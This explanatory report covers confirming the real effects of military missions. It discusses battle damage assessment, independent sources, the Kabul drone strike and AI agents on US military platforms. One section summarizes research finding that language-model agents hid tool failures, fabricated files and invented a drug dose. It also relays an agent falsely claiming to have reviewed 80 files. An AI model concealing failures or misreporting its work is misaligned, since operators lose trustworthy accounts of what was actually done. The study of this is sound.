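# Confirming real-world effects before accepting a report that a military mission is complete

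## Why a completion report does not show that the effect occurred

After a mission, armed forces ask separately whether the unit followed its orders and whether this had the effect the commander wanted. A completion report is a statement by whoever acted that the task is done, so it covers only the first question. Other people usually have to check for the effect, using satellites, drones, intercepted signals or observers on the ground. For strikes, US forces call this battle damage assessment. Armed forces were doing such checks long before AI agents, the language-model programs that now carry out tasks and write reports on military networks, but agents raise the same problem.

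In a hypothetical but ordinary mission, a commander wants an enemy air-defense radar off the air before 0400, when transport aircraft have to fly past it. The operations center sends a strike order. At 0312 a jet releases two guided bombs, and its crew watches both explode at the ordered coordinates and reports the target destroyed. At 0405 the radar detects the transports, because the enemy had driven it two kilometers down the road at dusk and the bombs had destroyed an empty shed.

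That mission contains four claims, each with its own evidence:

1. The order went out. The operations center's message log settles this.
2. The crew took the action. The aircraft's own data record the release.
3. The weapons reached the place. Cockpit video shows two explosions at the right coordinates.
4. The intended effect followed. Only the radar's behavior, or a close look at the rubble, could show this, and the crew had neither.

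The crew was right that it had its order and had dropped the bombs on the given coordinates, but it was wrong about the radar, although nobody had lied. Radar silence at 0320 would not have shown that the strike had worked, because operators who hear jets overhead switch their sets off and turn them on again later.

Other missions can also fail to have their intended effect despite a truthful report. A driver leaves blood plasma at a hospital's loading dock and reports the delivery, but the dock's refrigerator has no power and the plasma spoils. A staff officer adds an aid clinic to the list of protected sites and reports the entry, but a drone unit is still using last night's copy, which omits the clinic. The list is a deconfliction measure (a step meant to keep friendly forces, civilians or aid workers from being hit).

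### Who acts, who assesses and who decides

US joint doctrine, the guidance shared by the US services, organizes strikes as a cycle of six phases. The commander sets objectives; staff develop and rank targets; planners match weapons and other capabilities to them; the commander approves the choices and assigns forces; units plan and fly the missions; and staff assess the results, which inform the next round. Within the execution phase, units follow a shorter sequence for each target. They find it, fix its location, track it, choose a weapon and get approval ("target"), strike it ("engage"), and assess the result. Because engaging and assessing are separate steps, a strike is not complete until units have checked what it did.

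Aircrews report completion in a standard mission report, which gives the mission number, target, time, weapons used and results seen. Crews normally file it after landing and radio urgent results from the air. The report is good evidence of what the crew did and fair evidence of where the weapons landed, but its only evidence of the effect is what the crew glimpsed from several kilometers away in the seconds after impact.

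Intelligence staff then compare the mission report with the cockpit video and any later imagery or intercepts, and they estimate how badly the strike damaged the target and whether it still works. Targeting staff advise the commander, who decides whether to strike again. This division of work is less strict in practice. A drone crew often strikes a target and then circles to watch it, so the people who carried out the strike also supply most of the evidence of its result.

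### How an AI agent comes to write a report

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools and report on them. A language model alone only continues text, so developers wrap it in a program that supplies a goal and a list of tools, such as a search function, a file reader and a form for tasking a drone. The model writes a line that names a tool and its inputs. The program runs the tool and adds the output, or an error message, to the text, and the model writes the next line. This repeats until the model writes a final message to the user.

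That final message is the agent's completion report. The model writes it as it writes everything else, by continuing the preceding text in the way its training favors. Unless a developer adds a check, nothing in the program compares the message with the earlier tool outputs. Suppose an agent submits the strike request against the radar, and the tool returns "accepted". The model can easily continue with a sentence such as "the radar is out of action", even though the agent only has evidence that the order was accepted.

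Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested what agents report when a tool fails. The name comes from research on organizations, where upward deception means that a subordinate hides bad news from a superior. Their definition is exact. Let g be the user's goal, τ the full record of what the agent did and observed, and R_f its final report. A function Φ returns 1 if the task looks accomplished and 0 if it does not. Upward deception occurs when

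Φ(R_f, g) > Φ(τ, g).

Since Φ has only two values, this can happen only when the report looks like success and the record shows failure. Despite the word "deception", the definition does not depend on intent.

The study tested 11 models on 200 tasks across eight scenarios, in fields such as medicine, economics and law. The agents could search the web and list the files in a directory, but the experimenters broke or removed other tools, which then returned error messages. Reviewers removed any pressure to succeed and any warning against making things up from the instructions. GPT-5 read the final answers and judged whether the agent had disclosed the problem.

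| What the agent faced | What counted against it | Average of 11 models | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-reading tool broken | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
| File readable but useless for the question | Answered without reporting the gap | 76.4% | 55% to 90% |
| File unreadable, similar file beside it | Silently used the other file | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90% |
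| No download tool | Hid the failed download | 72.1% | 30% to 97.5% |
| No download tool | Fabricated the file | 22.3% | 5% to 42.5% |
| Document does not exist online | Hid the failed download | 60.7% | 0% to 82.5% |
| Document does not exist online | Fabricated the file | 45.0% | 0% to 70% |

In many runs, the agent's log plainly records the failure. One log contained "Dose found: None", and the agent had no source for the dose of the blood thinner Xarelto, yet its answer gave a specific number with a plausible explanation. The fabricated files are worse for anyone who has to accept such work, because a user who looked for the file would have found one. The agent wrote a document, saved it under the name the user had asked for, and analyzed it as if it had come from the web.

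GPT-5 scored zero on the nonexistent documents. It often wrote a substitute file there too, but it labeled the file as synthetic, and the judge counted that as honest. Guo and colleagues credit work that OpenAI had done against deception in that model. The same model hid the broken file reader in 62.5 percent of tasks and the missing download tool in 72.5 percent, so whatever OpenAI did had not spread far. (That GPT-5 also served as the judge is awkward, though the judge had only simple categories to choose between.)

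In tasks where the download tool was missing, the study reports that agents invented answers after a failed download at an average rate of 97 percent. This rate seems to count only runs in which the agent had already hidden the failure, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 100 percent although it hid the failure in only 30 percent of those tasks. If so, agents that hid the failure almost always invented an answer too, but the figure is little help in judging how common either behavior is.

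Some ordinary features of the instructions made agents more likely to hide failures. When the experimenters dropped the demand for a fixed answer format, three of the models with high concealment rates hid failures much less often; GLM-4.5's rate fell from 87.5 to 52.5 percent. Removing the follow-up task, so that the agent had only a download to report on, noticeably lowered the rate for two of the three. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anomalies cut the three models' rates from between 64 and 83 percent to between 25 and 50 percent. The version of *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, added a test of a dedicated tool for reporting failure. With this tool, concealment of the broken file reader fell from 92.5 to 25 percent, but concealment of the missing download tool fell only from 97.5 to 87.5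 percent.

The models date from 2025 or earlier and the tasks are office work, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for a command post in late 2026. But agents still falsely claim success. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) relays computer scientist Stuart Russell's account of a user who asked Anthropic's Claude Code to review 80 files. The agent reported reviewing all 80 but had opened only 11. This is one user's story at second hand, and how often current agents do this still needs to be measured properly.

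The experiment is also too easy a test in one respect, because the agent's own record contained the evidence of failure and an honest agent only had to repeat it. In the radar mission, the record would have shown that the order was accepted, the weapons were released and there were explosions at the coordinates. It would have shown no sign of failure, so even a perfectly honest agent would have made the crew's mistake. Better honesty training would remove reports that contradict the agent's own record, but it can't supply evidence that the agent never had.

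### Where the US military uses agents in late 2026

The main AI system in US command posts is Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the government. It combines drone video, satellite imagery, intelligence reports and other feeds on one map. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the user base at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September. Another official credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. That figure, about 340 a day, counts the targets struck, not those on which the strikes had their intended effect. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), the May testimony of the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, likewise gives only the number of targets struck.

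Maven's targeting relies mostly on computer vision models, which pick out objects in images. Language models came later. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, Palantir's documentation lists a tool called Maven Agent Studio, which gives users interactive assistants that can access their organization's data. Anthropic's Claude supplied the language model until a contract dispute in 2026, after which the Pentagon told its vendors to remove it. Pentagon demonstrations show a person picking a target, ordering the strike and then watching sensor feeds to monitor its effects, all on one screen.

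GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general portal for commercial AI tools, has far more agents. Stanley counted over 60,000 in May, and by late June his office, CDAO (2026), counted hundreds of thousands of agents and 1.6 million people who had used the portal. Many are agents only in a loose sense. They are custom assistants that staff build without writing code, to search regulations or summarize documents. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), Google's announcement of the tool for building them, describes it as being for unclassified work. Still, *Launch of Agent Designer*, from the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses), lists among the tool's benefits that operators can generate after-action reports automatically.

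Two documented uses come closer to agents that act or report in operations. Army Cyber Command has assigned agents to defend, secure and attack networks since April. Its commander said in October that people check the agents' work daily and that a human remains in the loop for all of it, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). A team from the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force built a "Spot Report Agent" for the White House's World Cup task force. A spot report is a short message about something that has just happened. The team's leader said the agent cut the process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. By that account, the agent sped up reports on events but did not certify the results of its own actions.

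Military reporting is moving onto the same platform. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026) made an application inside Maven the service's official tool for operational situation reports, with a release date of July 7. Units had previously written these reports by hand and consolidated them at each level of command. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, confirms the switch and adds that an agreement of October 1 opened Maven to every Marine command. Neither account describes agents filling in the reports. If agents ever do, the finding about fixed answer formats becomes relevant, because military reporting consists mostly of forms with set fields.

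Much of the rest is still planned or being tested. The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June to put agents into command systems such as Maven. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds, but will not select or strike targets on their own. The Army is testing COA-GPT, a planning aid, in experiments with soldiers, according to its *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* lists Thunderforge, another planning project, among research programs, which does not show that any command uses it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has proposed AI decision aids for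 ammunition resupply.

Official announcements, testimony and press coverage through November 2026 contain no case in which a language-model agent filed the completion report for a strike, a delivery or a deconfliction measure. This is weak evidence about classified networks, where such a case would leave no public trace. It would be a small step for an agent to file one, because one platform already holds the strike order, the sensor feed, the assistants and, for the Marines, the situation report. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a Pentagon intelligence security official called keeping track of how every agent performs a major challenge and expected that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

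## Choosing sources that do not share the same error

In the radar mission, the crew's report and the cockpit video agreed that the bombs had destroyed the target. The agreement meant little, because both were observations of the same shed from the same aircraft. A second source strengthens a judgement only if it is independent, meaning that its errors don't have the same cause as the first's. Counting reports doesn't show whether they are independent. Staff have to know what misleads each kind of source before they can choose two that make up for each other's weaknesses.

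### What each source shows and what misleads it

Video from aircraft and drones shows a target before, during and after a strike, including movement that still pictures miss. But a camera zoomed in on one vehicle does not show the next street, and no camera can show what is under a roof. Smoke and dust often cover the target for the first minutes after impact, when crews make their first reports. Some weapons also transmit video from a camera in the nose until they hit. That video is good evidence of where the weapon landed, but it ends before any damage is visible.

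Satellites can photograph places that aircraft can't safely reach, and analysts can compare new pictures with old ones of the same site. Ordinary photographs need daylight and a clear sky. Each records a single moment, and an enemy who knows the satellite's orbit can predict roughly when that will be. Photographs from above also don't show damage inside buildings. A bomb that explodes in a basement may leave little visible damage except a small hole in the roof.

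Radar imaging works at night and through cloud and smoke because it builds a picture from the echoes of radio pulses sent out by a satellite or aircraft. Software can compare two such pictures of the same ground and mark what has changed. But the pictures are hard to read. Tall buildings seem to lean toward the sensor and hide the ground behind them, and a metal corner can give as bright an echo as a truck. An analyst may be sure that something changed but unable to tell whether anything was damaged.

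Intercepted signals can show whether equipment still works. A radar that transmits is working, whatever the photographs suggest, and a unit that radios for spare parts reveals its condition. Silence is much weaker evidence of damage, because operators may have switched off when they heard jets, moved away, or started communicating by cable. An enemy who expects to be overheard can also broadcast false damage reports.

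Heat sensors detect infrared radiation from engines, fires and rocket exhaust. They are good at showing that something burned but poor at identifying it. Around dawn and dusk, a parked vehicle and the ground beneath it can reach the same temperature, making the vehicle nearly invisible to the sensor. Drones usually film in infrared at night, so their night video has the same weakness as a separate heat sensor.

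Open sources include phone footage, local news, social media posts and commercial satellite pictures. Residents film from street level, often before any official arrives. Their footage may be old, fabricated or from another town, and a clip reposted by a hundred accounts still counts as one source.

People on the ground can walk up to the wreck, look underneath it and ask the neighbors, which no sensor can do. They may be forward observers (soldiers who watch targets and direct artillery), air controllers (who do the same for aircraft) or partner forces. Their errors come from their own expectations and interests. An observer who called for the strike expects it to have worked, and a partner force may want the credit or another strike.

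Sending a ground team to confirm damage takes many people and can put them in danger. *Battle Damage Assessment* (Bell, 2004) gives Marines a training problem in which a platoon lands by helicopter to photograph the results of an airstrike on a terrorist camp. The platoon brings machine-gunners, a camera team and a team that specializes in questioning people. Recent imagery has shown the area to be secure. After the landing, a convoy of pickup trucks carrying heavy machine guns appears 20 to 30 minutes away, just as the platoon's attack helicopters run low on fuel. The transport helicopters can't return for 45 minutes. The scenario is fictional, but it realistically shows how overhead imagery can be out of date by the time anyone relies on it.

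Putting two sources side by side shows which errors a second source can correct.

| Pair of sources | What can mislead both | What the second source corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit video, then drone video | A roof, or a decoy that looks right | The brief view, and smoke if the drone stays |
| Drone video, then satellite photograph | Cloud, a roof, or a decoy that looks right | The narrow view |
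| Satellite photograph, then radar image | Damage indoors, or a metal decoy of the right shape | Cloud and darkness |
| Radar image, then intercepted signals | Equipment that left in silence while a wrecked decoy stayed behind | Whether equipment that looks damaged still transmits |
| Intercepted signals, then a ground observer | An observer who already knows what the intercept said | Silence with several possible causes |
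| One news report, then another | A single original video | Possibly nothing |

### Decoys and staged damage

Unlike bad weather, an enemy can deliberately try to mislead several sensors at once. An inflatable launcher is enough to deceive a camera, but it also needs a heater inside to deceive a heat sensor, metal to deceive radar, and a transmitter to deceive anyone listening for radio signals. Each extra kind of sensor it has to deceive makes the decoy more expensive and harder to move, so an attacker has a practical reason to mix kinds of sensor instead of just adding more cameras.

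An enemy can stage damage after a strike to mislead the assessment and persuade the attacker not to return. Crews can burn tires beside an intact launcher, paint a crater on a runway, or leave a real wreck in view and drive the working vehicle away. The assessment should therefore rely most on whether the target still functions and least on how it looks. A launcher that fires or a runway that launches aircraft clearly works. An enemy who wants to use its equipment has to reveal this eventually, but the attacker may not be able to wait that long.

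The side that suffers an attack also controls much of the news about it. According to the Wikipedia article *Battle damage assessment*, the British military misled the media after the air attacks at Bluff Cove in the 1982 Falklands War. Fewer than 50 people had died, but published figures ran from 400 to 900 killed and wounded. The article also says the false figures are thought to have contributed to the weak Argentine resistance when the British attacked Port Stanley, though that link is hard to establish because a garrison can resist weakly for many reasons. An Argentine analyst who treated the same high figure in several newspapers as independent confirmation would have counted one British deception several times.

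### How a cued second look inherits the first mistake

Armed forces rarely point their sensors at random. In cross-cueing, staff use a detection by one sensor to direct another to the same place. Suppose that, on the night after the failed strike, they go looking for the radar again:

1. A signals receiver picks up a transmission and works out that it came from somewhere in an area two kilometers across.
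2. The command system creates a cue with a location, a time and a label, "air-defense radar".
3. Staff, or software acting for them, send a drone to the area.
4. The drone's operator searches for an air-defense radar, sees a truck with a box-shaped load and reports one.
5. The command system merges the two reports into a single symbol on the map, backed by two sources.

The cue is a sensible way to search because the receiver covers a wide area but can't identify a truck, while the drone's camera can identify one but would need days to search the province. Missile defense uses the same division of work. CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)* describes US warning satellites that scan large areas for launches, can examine smaller areas closely, and cue missile defenses.

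Step 4 is weaker confirmation than it looks, however. The drone went where the receiver pointed, so if the receiver gave the wrong location, the drone searched the wrong area. The operator also knew the target had been labeled a radar, and a blurred truck looks more like a radar to someone who expects one. Operators also tend to stop searching once they find something that fits, so they could miss the real radar parked in the next village. The camera adds its own view of the truck's shape, but the operator's expectation has already influenced how they interpret it.

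Cueing can spoil damage assessment in the same way. After the strike at 0312, the crew's coordinates would go to whoever schedules satellite pictures. The satellite would photograph those coordinates and show a ruined shed in far more detail than the cockpit video. The new picture would be accurate but would support a false report, because nobody had asked for a picture of the road where the radar now stood.

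Staff can make a cued look more independent in several ways, although these are suggestions and not a description of current US practice. They can give the second viewer the area without the label and record what that viewer sees before revealing it. They can mix in a few places where nothing happened, to learn how often the viewer mistakenly reports a target there. They can also search a ring around the reported position, which for the radar would have meant two kilometers of road. Each report should name the sensor it came from and the cue that sent the sensor there. Maven could make this information easier to trace or hide it altogether, depending on whether a user can open a symbol on its map and see the sensor and cue behind it.

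### Two kinds of physics in missile warning

Warning of a nuclear attack is the standard case in which armed forces ask for two kinds of physical evidence. This is called dual phenomenology, meaning that two sensors that work on different physical principles detect the same event. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines the rules in a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces. His institute obtained the instruction in 2018 through a freedom-of-information request. Parts are blacked out, and a newer version may have replaced it.

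The instruction defines warning coverage as the ability to provide dual-phenomenology detection of missiles launched from land or submarines, and bases that coverage on infrared and radar systems. Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust soon after launch. Ground radars, at sites that include Alaska, Greenland and Britain, detect the missile itself once it has climbed above their horizon. The two systems are prone to different errors. Solar glare can look hot to an infrared satellite but returns no radar echo, and radar can pick up an orbiting satellite, which has no hot exhaust for the infrared sensors to detect.

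Operators handle an event in three stages. In detection, they distinguish a launch or explosion from background noise (the instruction's examples are aurora, solar glare and interference). In discrimination, they determine whether the event threatens the United States or its interests, and in notification, they pass the result to command centers. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but cannot reduce it to zero. Hayes interprets dual phenomenology as a way to ensure that only corroborated events lead to nuclear alerts, but the passages he quotes define coverage and do not require both sensors to agree before anyone sounds an alarm.

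The managers of each type of sensor rate its coverage green if it covers at least 75 percent of the threat area, yellow if it covers 25 percent or more, and red if it covers less. Leaders can therefore know in advance where only one type of sensor could detect a launch. Strike planners could also benefit from knowing, before an attack, whether only one type of sensor can observe the target.

Several smaller rules in the instruction separate real independence from things that resemble it:

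- For shorter-range missiles, an area counts as green only if two infrared satellites can see all of it from different angles. Two angles help to locate the launch and to expose glare that appears from one side only. They are little use against a real fire, because both satellites measure heat.
- Sensor reports travel over two communication paths in case one fails. The correlation center that receives them deletes the second copy, so one detection can't pass for two.
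- In peacetime, an operator at a theater warning unit must take two separate actions to release a missile report, for example by entering the release command twice. Hayes stresses that this differs from the rule that requires two people. The second action catches a slip of the hand, but not a mistaken belief that a missile has launched.

Asking an AI agent "are you sure?" is similar to that second press of the button. It may catch a slip, but the agent is still working from the same record.

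The instruction also has a looser standard for missiles fired within a region, whose flights are short. Regional commanders adopted "assured" warning, which, despite its name, is less certain because it favors speed and accepts more false reports. After a report goes out, the Missile Warning Center works out whether the event was real, and a unit that has released a false report must cancel it immediately, both by data message and by voice. The standards differ because a false alarm that sends soldiers into shelters wastes minutes, while a false alarm of a nuclear attack could start a war.

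Missile warning is easier than strike assessment in two ways. A large missile in flight is always hot and fast, while a destroyed bridge, radar and headquarters all look different. Warning satellites and radars also watch all the time, while a unit that has just bombed something gets whichever sensor is free. Even so, the parts of the warning system aren't fully separate. Hayes notes that its regional and nuclear sides use the same satellites and ground stations, so one fault could affect both.

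### What a second source adds, in numbers

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a second source should change a probability. The numbers here are illustrative, because finding real rates would require inspecting many targets afterward, which is rarely possible in war.

Suppose staff think there is a 0.70 chance that a strike destroyed its target, which is odds of 0.70 to 0.30, or 2.33 to 1. A source reports "destroyed" for 90 percent of destroyed targets and 20 percent of surviving targets, so that report is 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5 times as likely if the target was destroyed. Multiplying the odds by 4.5 gives 10.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.91.

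A second source with the same rates and independent errors multiplies the odds by 4.5 again. The odds become 47 to 1, a probability of 98 percent, which is above the 95 percent that US joint guidance requires for CONFIRMED, the highest of its three confidence levels for damage judgements.

Now let the second source copy the first with probability *c* and judge for itself the rest of the time. Once the first source has reported "destroyed", the chance that the second does too is

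*c* + 0.90(1 − *c*) if the target is destroyed, and

*c* + 0.20(1 − *c*) if it survived.

With *c* = 0.5, these chances are 0.95 and 0.60. Their ratio is 1.58, which raises the odds to 16.6 to 1 and the probability to 0.94, just below the 95 percent threshold. With *c* = 1, both chances are 1 and the second report doesn't change the odds. Under these assumptions, the second source can copy the first about 40 percent of the time before the probability falls below 95 percent.

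The same method works for an agent. Suppose it claims success whenever the mission succeeded and also in 45 percent of failures. Its claim then multiplies the odds that the mission succeeded by 1 / 0.45, or about 2.2. The 45 percent matches Guo and colleagues' average for invented documents, but their figure is not evidence about strikes.

| Evidence, all reporting success | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
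| Starting estimate | 2.3 to 1 | 0.70 |
| One source | 10.5 to 1 | 0.91 |
| Two independent sources | 47 to 1 | 0.98 |
| Two sources, second copies first half the time | 16.6 to 1 | 0.94 |
| Two sources, second always copies first | 10.5 to 1 | 0.91 |
| Agent alone | 5.2 to 1 | 0.84 |
| One source and an agent with independent errors | 23 to 1 | 0.96 |
| One source and an agent that copies it half the time | 14.5 to 1 | 0.94 |
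| One source and an agent that only repeats it | 10.5 to 1 | 0.91 |

The row with 0.96 is the dangerous one because it seems to allow one camera and one agent to confirm a strike between them. That is correct only if the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the camera's, and an agent on a command platform would usually be reading the camera's output or an analyst's note about it. The average of 45 percent also hides the failures that leave no trace in the agent's record, such as the empty shed. For those, the agent's rate of false claims could be close to 100 percent, and its report would add nothing in the cases where staff needed help.

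If the second source reports "survived" after the first reported "destroyed", the odds that the target was destroyed fall from 10.5:1 to 1.3:1, a probability of 0.57. The result is the same however often the second source copies the first, unless it always does, because a copy never disagrees and any disagreement must come from a fresh look. The agent in the example never reports failure after a success, so a report of failure from it would be conclusive. Real agents will sometimes report a failure that didn't happen, but their reports of failure should still be much stronger evidence than their reports of success. A rule for accepting reports could treat the two differently.

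Having more people look at the same picture helps less than it seems to. Suppose 20 percent of surviving targets are wrongly reported as destroyed, 15 points because of smoke or a decoy in the picture and 5 because of careless reading. Perfect readers would remove the 5 points. Even if they also recognized every destroyed target, the odds that a target reported destroyed was destroyed would reach only 15.6 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Meeting the threshold would take a different picture.

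### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

A US strike in the last days of the war in Afghanistan shows that many observers can make the same mistake. On 26 August 2021 a bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. Three days later a US drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard about three kilometers from the airport. Officials believed the car carried explosives for ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, and announced they had stopped an attack. But the missile had killed ten civilians, seven of them children. According to NZ Herald, the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a California-based aid organization, Nutrition and Education International.

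The strike cell, the team that controlled the strike, had plenty of information. In a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021), its commander, General Frank McKenzie, said that leaders had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence in the 36 hours before the strike. Some of it conflicted. A recurring element was that the attackers would use a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. On the morning of the strike, as many as six Reaper drones watched a compound that the intelligence had linked to ISIS-K.

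The rest of the day resembled a cued search. At 8:52 a white Corolla stopped at the compound and its occupants took a bag from a man there, so the drones followed it. At 9:35 it reached a second compound, where the men later unloaded bags and jugs. At about 11:20 a separate intelligence report said that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies, which seemed to match the drone footage. In the afternoon the drone watchers saw men load the trunk with what the watchers took for explosives. The missile hit at 4:53, after they had followed the car for about eight hours.

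Those eight hours of surveillance produced very little independent evidence that the car was a bomb. The drones used the same general kind of camera and followed the same car because of the same cue. The intelligence was partly independent, since McKenzie described most of it as signals-based, but it concerned a plot, and only the people watching connected that plot with this car. McKenzie said "we now know" that the second compound included an office of Ahmadi's employer, the kind of fact that someone at the gate could have learned but a drone could not. He said there had been no Americans or proxies on the ground. According to the NZ Herald, officials later thought the supposed explosives were probably water bottles.

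Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, led the independent investigation and interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. The Department of Defense's one-page summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), reports that he found execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, but no violation of law (CIVCAS means civilian casualties). In Air & Space Forces Magazine, Said attributed the failure to how the intelligence was linked to "that house and that car", not to the intelligence itself. He and McKenzie don't quite agree about the house. McKenzie maintained that the first compound was definitely an ISIS-K site and pointed out that rockets were launched from it less than a day later. If he was right, the original cue was good and the error began when a car drove in and out.

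The military then treated the explosion as evidence that the strike had worked. The fireball was much larger than a Hellfire should produce, and the strike cell reported a secondary explosion, meaning that something at the target had also blown up. The next day a Pentagon general told reporters the strike had hit its target and mentioned a significant secondary explosion, according to Rev's *Pentagon John Kirby & Hank Taylor Press Briefing Transcript August 30* (2021). On 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the secondary explosions made it "a reasonable conclusion" that the car had held explosives, Good Morning America reported. He also said the military had monitored the situation "through various means".

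A fireball is good evidence of a bomb only if harmless cars rarely produce one when hit. If 20 percent of harmless cars and 90 percent of car bombs did, a fireball would raise a starting estimate of 0.70 that the car held a bomb to 0.91. But courtyards contain fuel and cooking gas. If 60 percent of harmless cars hit in such places produced a similar fireball, the estimate would rise only to 0.78. Central Command's analysts later decided that the most likely cause was a propane tank immediately behind the car, though they could not rule out a small amount of explosive. Several cameras at different angles would all have accurately recorded the secondary explosion, which was real but misinterpreted.

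The absence of a later car bombing at the airport could not have revealed the mistake either. If the car had carried a bomb, the strike would have prevented the attack, and if it was an aid worker's car, there was no attack to prevent.

Missing the civilian deaths was a different kind of error, because the drone video did contain evidence of them. When the strike cell rewatched its footage with reports of casualties in mind, it found a few partly hidden figures moving in the compound. Analysts saw possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike, according to a New York Times reporter's summary of a Central Command investigation, relayed by Common Dreams. The Times published a redacted version of the investigation in January 2023, as reported in JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone strike* (2023). Central Command acknowledged about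 six hours after the strike that civilians might have died, but officials kept defending the strike for days.

Evidence from outside the strike cell helped to change the official account. McKenzie confirmed that his investigators used some of the New York Times's video work along with the military's own material. Unlike the strike cell, the journalists had not spent eight hours expecting a bomb. Said's recommendations include procedures against confirmation bias, better sharing of the overall picture during a mission and a review of how strike teams check for civilians, all of which apply before a strike. According to the summary, the first reviews after the strike failed to assess the facts accurately because staff carried them out in a hurry.

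Said also warned against drawing wider lessons from what he called a "very unique" strike, made in little time and under a high threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes this and argues that his own account raises profound questions about the drone program's basic methods. The car was minutes from a crowded airport, and that time pressure partly explains the decision to fire, but it explains much less about the later assessment. When Milley cited the explosion as evidence, the military had had three days to ask what else in a Kabul courtyard might explode, and it did not give the public an answer until 17 September.

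## Using software to judge whether the effect occurred

The Kabul footage showed people in the courtyard, but the strike cell found them only when it watched again looking for casualties. Software could recheck every recording, which few staffs could do in a campaign that strikes 340 targets a day. It is much less clear that software can judge whether the effect occurred. Image classifiers often miss the kind of damage a single precise strike causes. Language models often have only an agent's own record to go on, and confident wording biases their judgements.

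### Comparing pictures from before and after

A damage classifier uses two overhead pictures of the same place, one from before the attack or disaster and one from after. The software lines them up and usually takes each building's outline from a map or from the earlier picture. A neural network turns both pictures into numbers that describe shapes and textures, compares the two sets, and gives a probability for each level of damage. The network learns from buildings whose damage people have already labeled.

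Much of the research on judging damage with software has used xBD, a 2019 collection of satellite images from 19 disasters such as earthquakes, floods and wildfires, with outlines of about 850,000 buildings. Its four damage levels run from no damage to destroyed and describe visible signs such as missing roof parts, collapsed walls and scorching. Recent classifiers score about 0.80 on xBD in macro-F1, a measure on which 1 is perfect and rare damage levels count as much as common ones.

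That score doesn't show whether a network judged the building or its surroundings. A tornado can damage most of one block and none of the next, so a network can score well by judging the street. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested nine classifiers for this shortcut in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*. They first looked at damaged buildings with mostly intact neighbors. Then, for seven of the classifiers, they cut buildings out of the images and pasted them, pixels unchanged, into other neighborhoods.

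They also tried a remedy that keeps the existing classifier unchanged and adds two networks. One is given only the building and a thin rim around it. The other was trained on pictures with swapped surroundings, to teach it not to rely on the surroundings. For each damage level *c*, the software adds up the logarithms of the three networks' probabilities, Σ log *p*ₖ(*c*), and picks the level with the highest total. Because the logarithm of a probability near zero is a very large negative number, one network can outweigh the other two by giving a level a probability near zero.

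| Test | Existing classifiers | With the two added networks |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged building among intact ones: found | 50–68% | 59–66% |
| Damaged building pasted among intact ones: found | 11–23% | 42–54% |
| Intact building pasted among damaged ones: false alarm | 73–87% | 27–44% |
| Damaged building among intact ones, radar picture after the event: found | 8–12% | 7–11% |

When the experimenters removed the pasted building and left only the damaged surroundings, the classifiers still labeled 56 to 89 percent of the empty plots as damaged.

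These classifiers do worst when a bomb destroys one building in an intact street. False alarms also matter, because an enemy who burned the sheds around an intact headquarters would have a fair chance of getting the software to count the headquarters as damaged. This is an inference from pasted pictures, not a tested deception.

Classifiers have even more trouble with unfamiliar places. The same study tested three of the classifiers on İslahiye, a Turkish town hit by the 2023 earthquakes that was not in their training data. One classifier found only one of the town's 72 destroyed buildings, and the other two found just under a third. With the added networks, the three found between 32 and 42 percent. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) also treats unseen events and regions as an open difficulty, and notes that human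 experts still produce most emergency damage maps by eye.

None of these tests covers war damage, and labeled pictures of it are scarce. *Changes in Gaza* (2025) released what it describes as the first open before-and-after benchmark for the Gaza Strip, with 922 pairs of pictures. Each pixel is 3.2 meters wide, so a small house fills about nine pixels.

### Measuring change with radar

Radar satellites have produced the larger results on war damage. They record the strength of each echo and its phase, the point in the wave's cycle at which it arrives. When a satellite returns to nearly the same position, a building that is still standing gives nearly the same pattern of echoes, but one reduced to rubble scatters the pulse differently. Comparing the two passes works at night and through cloud.

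The measure of similarity is called coherence:

γ = |Σ *s*₁*s*₂\*| / √(Σ|*s*₁|² · Σ|*s*₂|²)

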